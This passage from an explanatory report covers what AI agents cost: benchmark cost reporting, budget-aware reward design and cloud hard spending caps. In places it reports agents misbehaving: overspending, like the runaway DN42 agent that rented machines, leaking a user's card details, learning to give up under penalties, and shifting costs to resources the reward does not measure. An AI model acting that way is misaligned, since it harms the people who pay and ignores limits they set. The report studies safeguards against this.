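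Reporting cost beside accuracy reveals runaway runs only if they happen during the test, so a company still needs a limit on the cost of each run.

### Caching and scaffolding alter the bill

HAL counts cached text at full price, although SWE-Agent uses caching. This overstates the cost of long runs the most, because agents reread the most text in them. It can therefore change how agents rank by cost, as well as their reported costs.

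Leaderboards can report very different results for the same model. GPT-5 with SWE-Agent solved 46% of HAL's 50 SWE-bench tasks at $3.26 per task. With a simpler scaffold, it solved 69% of Vals AI's 500 tasks at $0.27 per task. The tokens that Vals AI lists would cost at least $0.72 per task at HAL's input price, so the $0.27 probably includes a discount for caching. HAL's cost is still more than four times that $0.72, and the difference must come from the scaffold, the settings or the choice of tasks.

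Changing only the scaffold can reverse a judgment about a model. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce published research. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 42.2% for $169 with a scaffold built for that benchmark, while the page *Claude Opus 4.5* reports 77.8% for $87 with Claude Code. The Claude Code result also beats Claude Opus 4.1's 51.1% for $412, which had been that model's only result on the cost-accuracy frontier. Opus 4.1 was the most expensive model.

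*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that replacing a full, structured task specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7%.

Publishing cached tokens separately would solve the caching problem. A benchmark can name the exact scaffold version and test several scaffolds, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A buyer should treat the published cost as a property of the whole agent and measure it again on their own tasks.

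The way a benchmark presents questions can also distort cost measurements. NovelQA gives a model all its questions about a novel at once, so the model reads the book only once. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieving relevant passages cost half as much as reading the whole book in that setting. When users asked one question at a time, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much. Even an accurate token count from the benchmark would therefore mislead someone building a chatbot for readers, who would ask questions one at a time.

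### Costs outside the run

Reporting run cost more accurately doesn't reveal product cost or externalities. To detect externalities, a leaderboard would also have to record the agent's requests to outside systems.

By inspecting logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. The leak could cost the user thousands of dollars, even if both runs used the same number of tokens.

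To measure product cost, a benchmark would have to run the finished code on realistic workloads, as SWE-fficiency does. If a patch by Claude Opus 5 saved $2 a month in server time compared with DeepSeek's, it would recover the extra $1.19 in less than three weeks. But DeepSeek's patch could just as well be cheaper to run, and the models' scores and token counts don't indicate which is.

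## Training agents to work within a budget

A leaderboard that reports costs helps buyers choose between agents, but it doesn't make the agents cheaper. Developers can do that by making cost part of the reward during training. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for using fewer tokens, tool calls and steps, and for writing code that runs faster.

### What happens to a cost the reward leaves out

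*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, even if that saves very little effort. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues call such damage a negative side effect. They add that the aim is to avoid negative externalities rather than all side effects, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

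*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The person gives a machine a reward that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes that reward.

If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the machine would not have settled.

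An invented example with two attributes, success and money, shows the effect. A company gives an agent $100 for a task that is worth $50 if it succeeds. Each round of work costs $2 and halves the chance of failure, which is 100% before the first round. After n rounds, the company's expected gain is

50(1 − 1/2ⁿ) − 2n dollars.

| Rounds | Money spent | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
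| 1 | $2 | 50% | $23.00 |
| 4 | $8 | 94% | $38.88 |
| 10 | $20 | 99.9% | $29.95 |
| 25 | $50 | almost 100% | about $0 |
| 50 | $100 | almost 100% | −$50.00 |

Four rounds are best for the company. But if only success counts toward the reward, another round always raises the reward slightly, so the agent spends the whole $100.

The company loses money here only because the agent has so much to spend. With $20, the agent would still spend everything, but the company would gain about $30. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm is certain if any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Without a ceiling on the cloud bill, the company's money can fall very far.

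### When an omitted cost stays low

The argument assumes that the agent can always get more reward by using more resources. This is often false with a pass-or-fail test. Once the agent is sure its code passes, using more resources doesn't increase its reward, so training pushes resource use neither up nor down.

The argument also holds only if the machine already uses its resources fully, so that any improvement makes something else worse. Real programs are often wasteful, and a single change can make them both more reliable and more efficient. For example, a programming language's built-in sorting function is easier to use correctly than a hand-written one and usually faster. An agent trained only on correctness may well learn such habits, because the efficient solution in these cases is also the easiest to find.

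In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to write correct programs, with no reward for speed. On 306 test tasks, the number of correct programs rose from 34 to 153, and the number that were also faster than a simple baseline program rose from 25 to 97. Training on correctness alone therefore produced many more fast programs, but the share of correct programs that did not beat the baseline also rose, from 26% to 37%. The newly solved tasks may be harder to speed up, so this doesn't show that training made the model's code slower.

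The theorem assumes a fixed reward, but developers can change a reward when they notice a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining if they update the reward often enough and the machine doesn't waste resources. However, updating works only for costs that someone sees, and a developer who looks only at test results has no reason to update the reward.

### How a penalty can make giving up optimal

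Developers can include cost in two standard ways. Let R be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let C be the cost of the run. With a penalty, training maximises the average of

R − λC,

where λ (lambda) is the amount of reward that each dollar of cost takes away. With a constraint, training maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a budget B.

*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) aims to design teams of agents that perform as well as possible while keeping average token cost and average response time below separate budgets. But a team can meet an average budget and still have some very expensive runs. In the earlier example of looping agents, 99 runs at $0.57 and one at $125 average about $1.80, which would meet a budget of $2 a run.

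The table shows the average reward under a penalty for two invented tasks.

| Choice | Chance of success | Cost | Reward if λ = 0.05 | Reward if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try an easy task | 90% | $1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Try a hard task | 30% | $5 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Give up immediately | 0% | $0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.1, the agent earns the most reward by giving up on every hard task. That may be the right decision if a success is worth $10, as this λ implies, because a 30% chance of $10 doesn't justify spending $5. But if solving a hard task is worth $100, the agent passes up an expected $30 to save $5. A single λ is right for every task only if all successes are worth about the same.

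A penalty can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose that with practice it could solve the hard task 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Early in training it succeeds only 5% of the time and averages 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. Training then pushes it to stop trying, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Developers can avoid this by rewarding savings only when the answer is right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *One Policy, Any Budget*, training small models to answer questions with a limited number of searches. A correct answer earned a bonus that grew with the share of the search budget left over, and a wrong answer earned none. The researchers also multiplied the bonus by the share of attempts at the same question that succeeded. If only a quarter succeeded, the bonus had a quarter of its full weight, so the model learned mainly to get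 the answer right.

On questions that require facts from several articles, one model trained this way answered 37.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when the bonus always had full weight and 34.8% without a bonus. Judging by the published ratios, it made about 1.1 searches per question, down from 1.5 without the bonus. The differences in accuracy are small, but searching less clearly didn't make the model less accurate.

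### Adjusting the penalty to meet a budget

A developer who sets the penalty weight λ doesn't know in advance how much the trained agent will spend. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that anyone with a firm requirement should use a constraint instead of a penalty. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a neural network's parameters.

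Sometimes no fixed λ keeps average spending close to the budget. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with the success rates and costs in the table above. If λ is below 0.06, the agent tries every task and spends $3 on average. If λ is above 0.06, it skips the hard tasks and spends $0.50 on average. With a budget of $2, the agent either overspends or leaves three-quarters of the money unused.

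The usual solution is to adjust λ during training. After each round, the training program calculates

new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − B)),

where η (eta) is a small number that controls how quickly λ changes. Overspending raises λ and underspending lowers it. In the example, if η is 0.025 and λ starts at 0, it rises to 0.025, 0.05 and then 0.075. The agent now skips the hard tasks, so λ falls to 0.0375. From then on, λ repeats a cycle of five rounds. The agent tries the hard tasks in three of them and skips them in two, so it spends exactly $2 a task on average.

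This assumes the agent adapts fully to every new λ, whereas real training changes the agent gradually. Large swings are a problem because a developer who saves the agent in the wrong round gets one that spends $3 a task. Ramirez and colleagues solved a similar problem by damping the changes in λ. They also note that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data.

### Whether agents can predict what they will spend

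To decide whether a task is worth continuing, an agent needs some idea of how much more of its budget the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models could predict this. They recorded each agent's complete run, then showed the model its work up to each turn and asked for a lower and an upper estimate of what it still needed. The model could also answer that success was no longer possible.

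The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, SWE-bench issues and a simulated warehouse. The budget was in tokens or turns for the first three, and in dollars, weeks and storage space for the warehouse. Lin and colleagues call the warehouse budget external because the agent's actions use it up. The DN42 agent's spending on rented cloud machines would also count against an external budget.

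An estimate scores zero if the true amount falls outside its range. Otherwise, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to the true amount. If an agent ends up using 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and a range of 600 to 950 scores zero.

Agents that solved more tasks were not reliably better at predicting their budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of the search questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71%, but only 23% of Opus's predicted ranges contained the true amount, compared with 37% of Sonnet's.

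Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and correct ranges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They give the same figure for two other pairs of measures elsewhere in the paper. Their results table lists success rates for 15 combinations of model and task, and the correlation across those is about 0.44. With so few combinations, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The study therefore shows that a capable agent can forecast poorly, but not how weak the link is in general.

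The evidence of over-optimism is stronger. For every model on every task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually began predicting failure only in the last fifth of the run.

Although these warnings came late, stopping each run when the model first called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

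Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 70 succeed at $1 each and 30 fail at $2 each, for a total of $130. Early stopping would save between $17 and $38. If the largest saving came with the largest loss, 4.2 successes, the company would save about $9 for each success it gave up. The actual saving would be smaller because these figures leave out the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate at every turn.

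A separate program can make the forecast with less computation. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts an agent's token use from the steps it has taken so far, without calling a language model. On SWE-bench Verified, its predictions took 33 milliseconds per run in total. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, stopping them according to its forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget that let the same share finish.

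Training also improves a model's own forecasts. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the box-pushing puzzle with example answers, and its accuracy at predicting success rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted improved less, and 47% contained the true amount after further training with rewards. When the researchers trained with rewards alone, the model collapsed and in some cases called every task impossible, much like an agent that avoids a penalty by giving up.

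### Rewards for staying within a stated budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven ways of rewarding agents that must work within different budgets. The agent reads its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after every turn. The researchers trained two small Qwen3.5 models, mainly on AppWorld, where agents write Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. They trained a separate agent for each unit of cost. The table gives the AppWorld budgets for the larger model.

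| Unit | Training budgets | Test budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (turns of the model) | 10, 15, 18, 22, 25, 29 | 4 to 36 |
| API calls | 10, 15, 18, 22, 26, 29 | 6 to 36 |
| Generated tokens | six values from 896 to 3,904 | 896 to 3,904 |

The next table shows how some of the rewards treat a run that uses half its budget and one that uses 1.5 times its budget. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each reward's within-budget success rate and the best rate for any reward at that budget.

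| Reward | Success at half the budget | Failure at half the budget | Success at 1.5 times the budget | Failure at 1.5 times the budget | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |

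Dual combines a fixed penalty for overspending with one that grows with the amount overspent. It adjusts the fixed penalty separately for each budget. The adjustment rule is like the one for λ above, but it targets how often the agent overspends rather than its average cost. A cap ensures that a success over budget never earns a lower reward than a failure within budget.

The part of the penalty that grows with the overrun matters because training compares several attempts at the same task. If all of them exceed the budget, the fixed penalty is the same for each, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that exceeded it least. The growing penalty is larger for an attempt that went 90% over than for one that went 10% over.

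Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks within it. Suppose an agent near its limit has a probability p of finishing within budget and will otherwise exceed it. Under Gate-Neg, continuing earns an average reward of p − (1 − p), so stopping is better whenever p is below 50%. Under Gate, continuing is worthwhile whenever p is above zero. Lamb and colleagues also suggest that the strong penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit.

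The researchers also tried cutting off training runs at the budget. This used less compute but worked less well, with an average gap of 7.6 points. An agent that never goes over budget in training doesn't experience the consequences of doing so.

The better rewards also worked at budgets not used in training, including step and call budgets outside the training range. The token tests covered only new values within the training range. Agents trained with step budgets kept their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

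Telling an agent its budget was not enough. Without the extra training, the larger model could see how many steps remained but solved only 37% of tasks within 36 steps. The ranking of the rewards is less certain, because most of the comparisons use a single training run and the gap between Dual and Gate is only 0.4 points.

### Rewarding fast code

All of these budgets limit run cost. Researchers have also trained models to reduce one part of product cost, the running time of the programs they write.

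The obvious method is to add running time to the reward. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that this barely helped on ordinary programming exercises. The original tests took an average of 0.09 seconds, so small random delays could determine which program received the higher reward. When the researchers retimed unchanged programs on the machines also running the training, each program's rank against human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

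They therefore wrote tests with larger inputs and timed the programs on separate machines. In their most successful setup for a seven-billion-parameter model, they ranked each program's speed against human solutions and gave incorrect programs no reward for speed. The table shows the results for this model, and its last two columns count only programs that are both correct and as fast as the top half or top 30% of human solutions.

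| Training | Correct | Correct and in the top half | Correct and in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Running time added, improved tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Rank among human solutions | about 47% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Adding raw running time made the model slightly faster but less often correct. The ranking made it much faster without reducing how often it was correct. A larger model improved too, from 30.7% to 50.4% in the top half.

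Chambon and colleagues also removed a step from GRPO, the training method described earlier. The usual version divides the differences in reward between attempts by their standard deviation. If eight programs are equally good and one happens to run while the machine is less busy, this division turns a tiny difference in reward into a strong training signal.

Jing and colleagues use a reward that is always higher for a correct program than for a wrong one. A failed program gets between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far it gets, and a correct one gets at least 0.15. The rest of a correct program's reward depends mainly on how much it closes the gap between a simple baseline and an expert's program. If the baseline takes ten seconds and the expert's program takes two, a program that takes four seconds closes 75% of the gap.

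With this reward, the model wrote 167 correct programs for the 306 test tasks, and 142 of them beat the baseline. With a reward based only on running time, it wrote 116 correct programs, and 97 of them beat the baseline. Training on correctness alone produced at least as many fast programs as the running-time reward did.

Average gains in efficiency can hide a few very slow programs, which matter most at scale. Chambon and colleagues report that an earlier method, Afterburner, improved efficiency overall but raised the share of programs slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%. Their own larger model improved how running time grows with the data on only 13% of problems, compared with 22% for the fastest human solutions.

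These studies reward agents for the speed of self-contained programs. Neither reward accounts for fees for outside services, servers that an agent leaves running, or how often a company will run the code. A slow function earns the same reward whether it runs once a year or a million times a day.

### Costs that move to an unmeasured resource

A budget on one resource can make an agent use more of another. Suppose an agent can write a function for $0.50 in tokens, and each request to the function will cost 0.2 cents. If the agent spends another dollar measuring and improving the function, each request will cost 0.1 cents, which saves $100 a month at 100,000 requests a month. But if the reward is 1 for a working function minus 0.1 for each dollar spent on the agent's run, the agent gets 0.85 for doing the extra work and 0.95 for skipping it, so training favours skipping it.

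Lamb and colleagues saw agents adapt in a similar but less harmful way. Under a budget of ten steps, agents trained with several of the rewards made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained only on success. The prompt had advised the agents to group their calls. Grouping can save money because the model rereads its history less often. With the numbers from the earlier table on loops, 20 steps with one call each require 580,000 input tokens. If the same 20 calls fit into ten steps and each call adds as much text as before, the agent reads only 280,000. The services that answer the calls still receive as many requests, so a step budget does not protect them.

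The token budgets leave a larger gap because they count the tokens the model writes but not the instructions or tool results it reads. An agent could open a 50,000-token log file and keep it in its history for 20 turns without the file counting against its budget. At $3 per million input tokens, reading the file 20 times would cost $3, or about $0.44 with caching. Using all of the largest token budget in the study, 5,186 tokens for the smaller model, would cost less than eight cents even at $15 per million output tokens.

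Researchers can check for such shifts by measuring resources that the reward leaves out. Sun and colleagues limited only the number of searches, but they also counted tokens and found that their method used fewer in total than the methods they compared it with. Jing and colleagues checked whether their faster programs used more memory. On a separate benchmark, running time improved by 3.9% and total memory use over the run improved by 4.3%. Because a shorter run also lowers that total, average memory use during the run stayed about the same.

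A developer could also give each resource its own budget, or convert everything to dollars and penalise the total. Lamb and colleagues leave training with budgets for several resources at once to future work. To include externalities, the developer would need a price for costs that never appear on the agent owner's bill. At Read the Docs' bandwidth price, a 200-megabyte download costs 1.4 cents. With a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, the download would lower the reward by only 0.0014, which could easily be too small to influence training compared with the difference in reward between success and failure.

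Budgets can also give an agent too little reason to stop once it has exceeded them. Under Gate, a run earns zero whether it goes slightly over budget or continues for hours. *Emergent Risk Awareness* describes a related incentive mismatch as limited liability.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes how an agent's losses end when its resources run out, while the person it works for may go on paying. A server that an agent leaves running is one such cost. In the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, agents trained with Gate generally went over budget by comparatively small amounts, so the weak incentive did not lead to runaway spending. But none of the rewards kept agents within budget every time, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff outside the agent.

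## Hard spending limits outside the agent

A hard limit cuts off an agent's spending whatever the agent does next, while an alert only reports that spending has passed a certain amount. The cloud company DigitalOcean warns customers in *Spend Alerts* that an alert budget is not a cap, and Cursor's *Spend alerts* tells users of the coding tool to set a limit if they want to cap costs.

*A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) describes an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. At $269 an hour, the rate that would explain the DN42 agent's bill, the 33 hours until 9 a.m. on Monday would cost about $8,900.

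A limit has a delay too, because the provider has to estimate the spending before it can act. If the limit is L dollars, the customer spends r dollars an hour and the provider reacts d hours late, total spending is about

L + rd dollars,

plus the cost of anything the limit doesn't stop.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps as a public preview in July 2026 (Nambi, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, 2026). They became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month.

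Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services eligible for spend caps: the Gemini API and Agent Platform, which run AI models, and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' programs on demand. Aleinikov's *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (2026) lists six, adding two services from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Neither list includes ordinary rented machines, databases or network traffic.

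When estimated spending passes the cap, Google refuses new requests to that service but finishes those already under way. It deletes nothing, and the project's other services keep running. Aleinikov explains that customers who wanted a hard limit previously had to write a program that disconnected the whole project from billing. That also shut down its databases and storage, often hours after the spending began.

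Google can now enforce caps faster because it estimates costs from list prices instead of waiting for final billing data. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose the service after about $800 in real charges. Nambi says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. For services without a fast estimate, the cap relies on ordinary cost data, which can take a day or more to arrive.

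The customer pays for any spending over the cap. If the accounting agent that spent more than $800 a minute had used a service with a $1,000 cap that took five minutes to act, the bill would have been about $5,000 instead of $50,000. Aleinikov recommends setting the cap at 80–90% of the most a customer can tolerate, but on a $1,000 budget this agent would have spent that margin in 15 seconds or less. It is safer to base the margin on how fast the program can spend than on a percentage of the budget.

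Two of the rules for restarting a service can also cost money. If someone lifts a cap by hand, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. Google also lifts every cap automatically at the start of the next month, so a stuck program that keeps retrying can start spending again.

### AWS spend limits

AWS announced its spend limits on September 16, 2026. They cover a whole project instead of a single service. According to its documentation, AWS is still releasing them to a limited number of customers. This may be why Convective's December 4 article *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* still tells readers to build their own cap.

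The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. The estimate includes machines that are already running, so an operator who discovers a runaway agent has to stop its machines before setting a low limit.

When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all its resources. The owner can restart the project by raising the limit, though some resources may need a manual restart. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

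Customers can also turn on three controls that act earlier, based on when AWS expects the project to reach its limit.

| Time before the expected limit | What AWS does | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 days | Blocks new resources | Existing machines keep running |
| About 5 days | Pauses idle resources | Needs 14 days of low activity |
| About 4 days | Pauses the most expensive resources | Covers five services |

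"Pausing" a resource can be fairly destructive. To pause an expensive rented machine, AWS saves a copy of its disks and then terminates the machine. To pause a customised AI model on reserved capacity in Bedrock, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's trained weights, so the customer has to train the model again.

AWS gives no figure for how quickly the limit acts. It describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budget. AWS typically updates Budgets data every 8 to 12 hours, so if the limits use the same data, they could act half a day late.

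AWS also doesn't say outright who pays for an overshoot. It promises that the limit keeps the bill from growing past the chosen amount, and its rules for restarting a project mention "usage that was not charged". Both suggest that AWS absorbs at least some of the excess. If so, AWS has a financial reason, which Google lacks, to shorten the delay.

AWS has since announced spending caps for Bedrock and a preview of Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within rules their company sets (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* adds that customers can now see an estimated cost for each agent.

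### The DN42 machines under each system

Neither system existed in May 2026, when the DN42 agent rented five large machines and added load balancers and Lambda functions. Google Cloud's caps still don't cover the equivalent machines and load balancers. A cap could stop functions similar to the Lambda functions, but the machines would keep running until someone noticed them.

An AWS spend limit covers the whole project, so it would stop the machines. The table shows total machine spending under a $100 limit, for one set of five machines and for the 25 sets that would explain the bill. The delays are assumptions.

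| Delay after reaching the limit | One set | 25 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $101 | $122 |
| 1 hour | $111 | $369 |
| 12 hours | $229 | $3,331 |

The 25 sets would reach $100 in 22 minutes, so nearly all the spending in the last row happens after the limit should have stopped it. With a 12-hour delay, the limit would save only about half of the $6,531. If AWS covers the spending above the limit, the operator would pay only $100 in every case.

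Some of the earlier controls would help more than others. AWS would not count the machines as idle because they had run for only a day. But one set already costs $259 a day, so AWS could block further copies as soon as the first cost estimate arrived. The control for expensive resources would cover the machines and the Lambda functions but not the load balancers.

Only a project's owner can change its limit, so an operator who gives an agent an owner's key also lets it raise that limit.

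### Refusing an action before it costs anything

A provider can avoid the delay by checking the price before the work starts. AWS does this for Braket, its service for renting quantum computers. If a student accidentally requests more repetitions of an experiment than the spending limit allows, Braket rejects the task before it runs. Kelly argues that agents need this kind of check because billing data arrives too late.

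Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, built one for calls to AI models. His gate is a small program that predicts how many tokens a call will use, based on the length of the prompt and on earlier calls. It allows the call only if

ĉ + zσ ≤ b,

where ĉ is the predicted number of tokens, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors, z sets the safety margin and b is the number of tokens left in the budget. If the errors follow a normal distribution, z = 1.645 means that only 5% of calls will use more than the left-hand side. For a predicted 3,000 tokens and a σ of 400, the gate requires 3,658 tokens to remain.

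Besanson compared the gate with a penalty on cost, like those used in training. In his simulation, the penalty rule allowed an action if its value exceeded λ times its cost, regardless of the remaining budget. He chose λ so that average spending would match the budget. The penalty rule overspent in 91.5% of the simulated runs, while the gate never overspent and used 99.9% of the budget.

The gate's result follows almost entirely from its design, since it refuses whatever it expects not to fit the budget. The 91.5% is harder to interpret. If spending varied evenly around the budget, about half the runs would overspend. If average spending matched the budget while 91.5% of runs exceeded it, the other runs must have fallen short by about 11 times as much, on average, as those runs overspent. Alternatively, the tuning may have been slightly off, so that average spending didn't match the budget.

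A developer could also aim below the budget. If spending has a standard deviation of 5% of the budget, aiming to spend 90% of the budget would lead to overspending in only about 2% of runs, but would leave a tenth of the money unused. The penalty rule also didn't take the remaining budget into account, whereas the agents trained with budgets in the previous section were shown it after every turn. The comparison supports the claim that a penalty can't guarantee that spending stays within a budget, but it doesn't show that trained agents would overspend nine times out of ten.

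Most of Besanson's tests used a simulated demand forecast for 400 products as the workload. These tests didn't run a model but generated token counts from a formula, with normally distributed noise that matched the gate's assumption. In the main test, the budget was so large that the gate blocked nothing, and the 47% saving in tokens came from shortening prompts and stopping loops.

Besanson also tested the predictions on token counts from real ChatGPT conversations. The margin meant to cover 95% of calls covered only 92%. Basing the margin on recorded errors instead of a normal distribution restored coverage to about 95%. The gate did worse against deliberate attacks, letting through every prompt designed to produce answers eight times as long as usual. These prompts cost 3.8 times the gate's upper estimate.

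A stricter gate could calculate each call's cost using the longest answer the provider allows. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with a 10,000-token prompt and a maximum answer of 4,000 tokens costs at most nine cents. The gate would never overspend on such calls, but with eight cents left it would block a call that would probably have cost four cents.

Rented machines are harder to price in advance because the charges continue until someone shuts the machines down. A gate would also need a planned running time and a way to switch the machines off when that time ends. With a $100 budget, the gate would have blocked the DN42 agent's request to run five machines for a day.

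Besanson has prepared a study with live agents on 50 tasks but has not yet run it, so it is still unclear how agents react to a refusal. One might finish the task with a cheaper method, while another might keep sending the same request.

### Hard limits by default

Optional limits don't help people who never open their billing settings. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, therefore argues that services that charge by use should have a default hard cap, which customers could remove by ticking a box to accept responsibility for the charges. He points out that coding agents have made it very easy to start programs that cost money, and that a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep.

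He doesn't propose an amount, and choosing one is the difficult part. A default of $20 would interrupt many ordinary projects, and a default of $10,000 would not have protected the DN42 operator. A cap set at twice the previous month's bill would not cover new projects, which have no previous bill and are where inexperienced users need the cap most.

The usual objection is that a cap can take down a live service. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That depends on the business. Suppose spending reaches the cap, and q is the probability that a fault caused it and not real demand. Let W be the money a fault would waste if nothing stopped it, and S the cost of interrupting real customers. Pausing is the cheaper choice on average if

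q > S/(S + W).

For a hobby project with S = $50 and W = $6,000, pausing is better even if the chance of a fault is only 1%. For a shop that would lose $10,000 in an outage, with the same W, pausing is better only if the chance of a fault exceeds 62.5%. On Google Cloud, a service can take up to an hour to recover fully after someone lifts the cap.

Heaton's advice fits this calculation. He suggests sorting services into those that should stop and those that must stay up, and keeping experiments in a separate project so that their cap can't affect the live system. For services that must stay up, he recommends an alert that reaches several people outside working hours. AWS similarly recommends its limits mainly for experiments and for live services that can tolerate a brief pause. A default cap with an easy opt-out is compatible with this advice, since a shop's owner can tick the box.

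Wrong cost data can trigger a pause too. During an AWS billing error in July 2026, one customer with an $18 threshold received warnings that costs had reached 78 million, according to nocode.tech's *AI infrastructure is a house of cards*. Customers could already set AWS to stop machines automatically at a threshold, which could have shut down healthy services. A provider could reduce this risk by checking that the estimate is physically possible, since a few small machines can't cost millions of dollars in a day.

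### Work that stops just before the end

A cap can also waste nearly finished work. If a job has used $95 of a $100 budget and needs another $10, stopping it saves $10 but loses the work that $95 paid for. Google's rule of finishing requests already under way doesn't prevent this, because an agent's task usually consists of many requests.

The amount of waste varied widely across Besanson's tests. In the simulated forecast, a budget of about half the tokens the job needed finished 49% of the products, so hardly any of it was wasted. He then grouped 50,000 recorded requests to a commercial AI service into tasks by their timing and replayed them with a budget of half the original token use. The gate allowed 36% of the requests, but only 14% of the tasks were finished.

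An agent can limit the loss by saving its work regularly, so that someone can resume the task later. A team can also reserve part of the budget for finishing, for example by starting no new tasks once 80% is spent. Letting the agent decide whether it is nearly done is riskier, because agents tend to underestimate how much more budget they need.

### Useful spending and waste

A cap limits useful spending as well as waste. Uber introduced one after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Each employee may spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay for Uber's software engineers in the US.

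Willison sees this as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but the hint is weak because a company may set a cap by what it can afford. The cap also doesn't directly limit Uber's total bill. A thousand employees who each used up two caps would spend $3 million a month.

At the uncached prices used earlier for looping agents, a $1,500 limit still pays for about twelve useless runs of 200 turns. The same limit stops an engineer who would have done valuable work with another $100. mabl (2026), a software-testing company, describes a team that kept reaching its monthly cap for Claude and mostly couldn't see what was using the tokens. The team wondered whether low caps might be useful anyway, because they force people to discuss how they use the tool.

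Better records would make that conversation more productive. Kelly describes a developer who built a small program that requires every model request to name its agent, task, user and team, and uses those labels to enforce spending limits. A limit of $5 per task would stop the looping agent in its 37th turn and let the engineer's other tasks continue.

A spending limit can sometimes work without anyone judging whether the spending is useful. A cap at the original budget would have stopped Amazon's matching project early, and someone would then have had to decide whether to spend another $1.6 million on it.

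Separate vendor caps also don't enforce one overall budget. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* points out that each cap covers only what its own vendor bills. An agent that uses three vendors with a $1,000 cap at each can spend $3,000, even if its task was worth only $500.

### Costs that reach someone else

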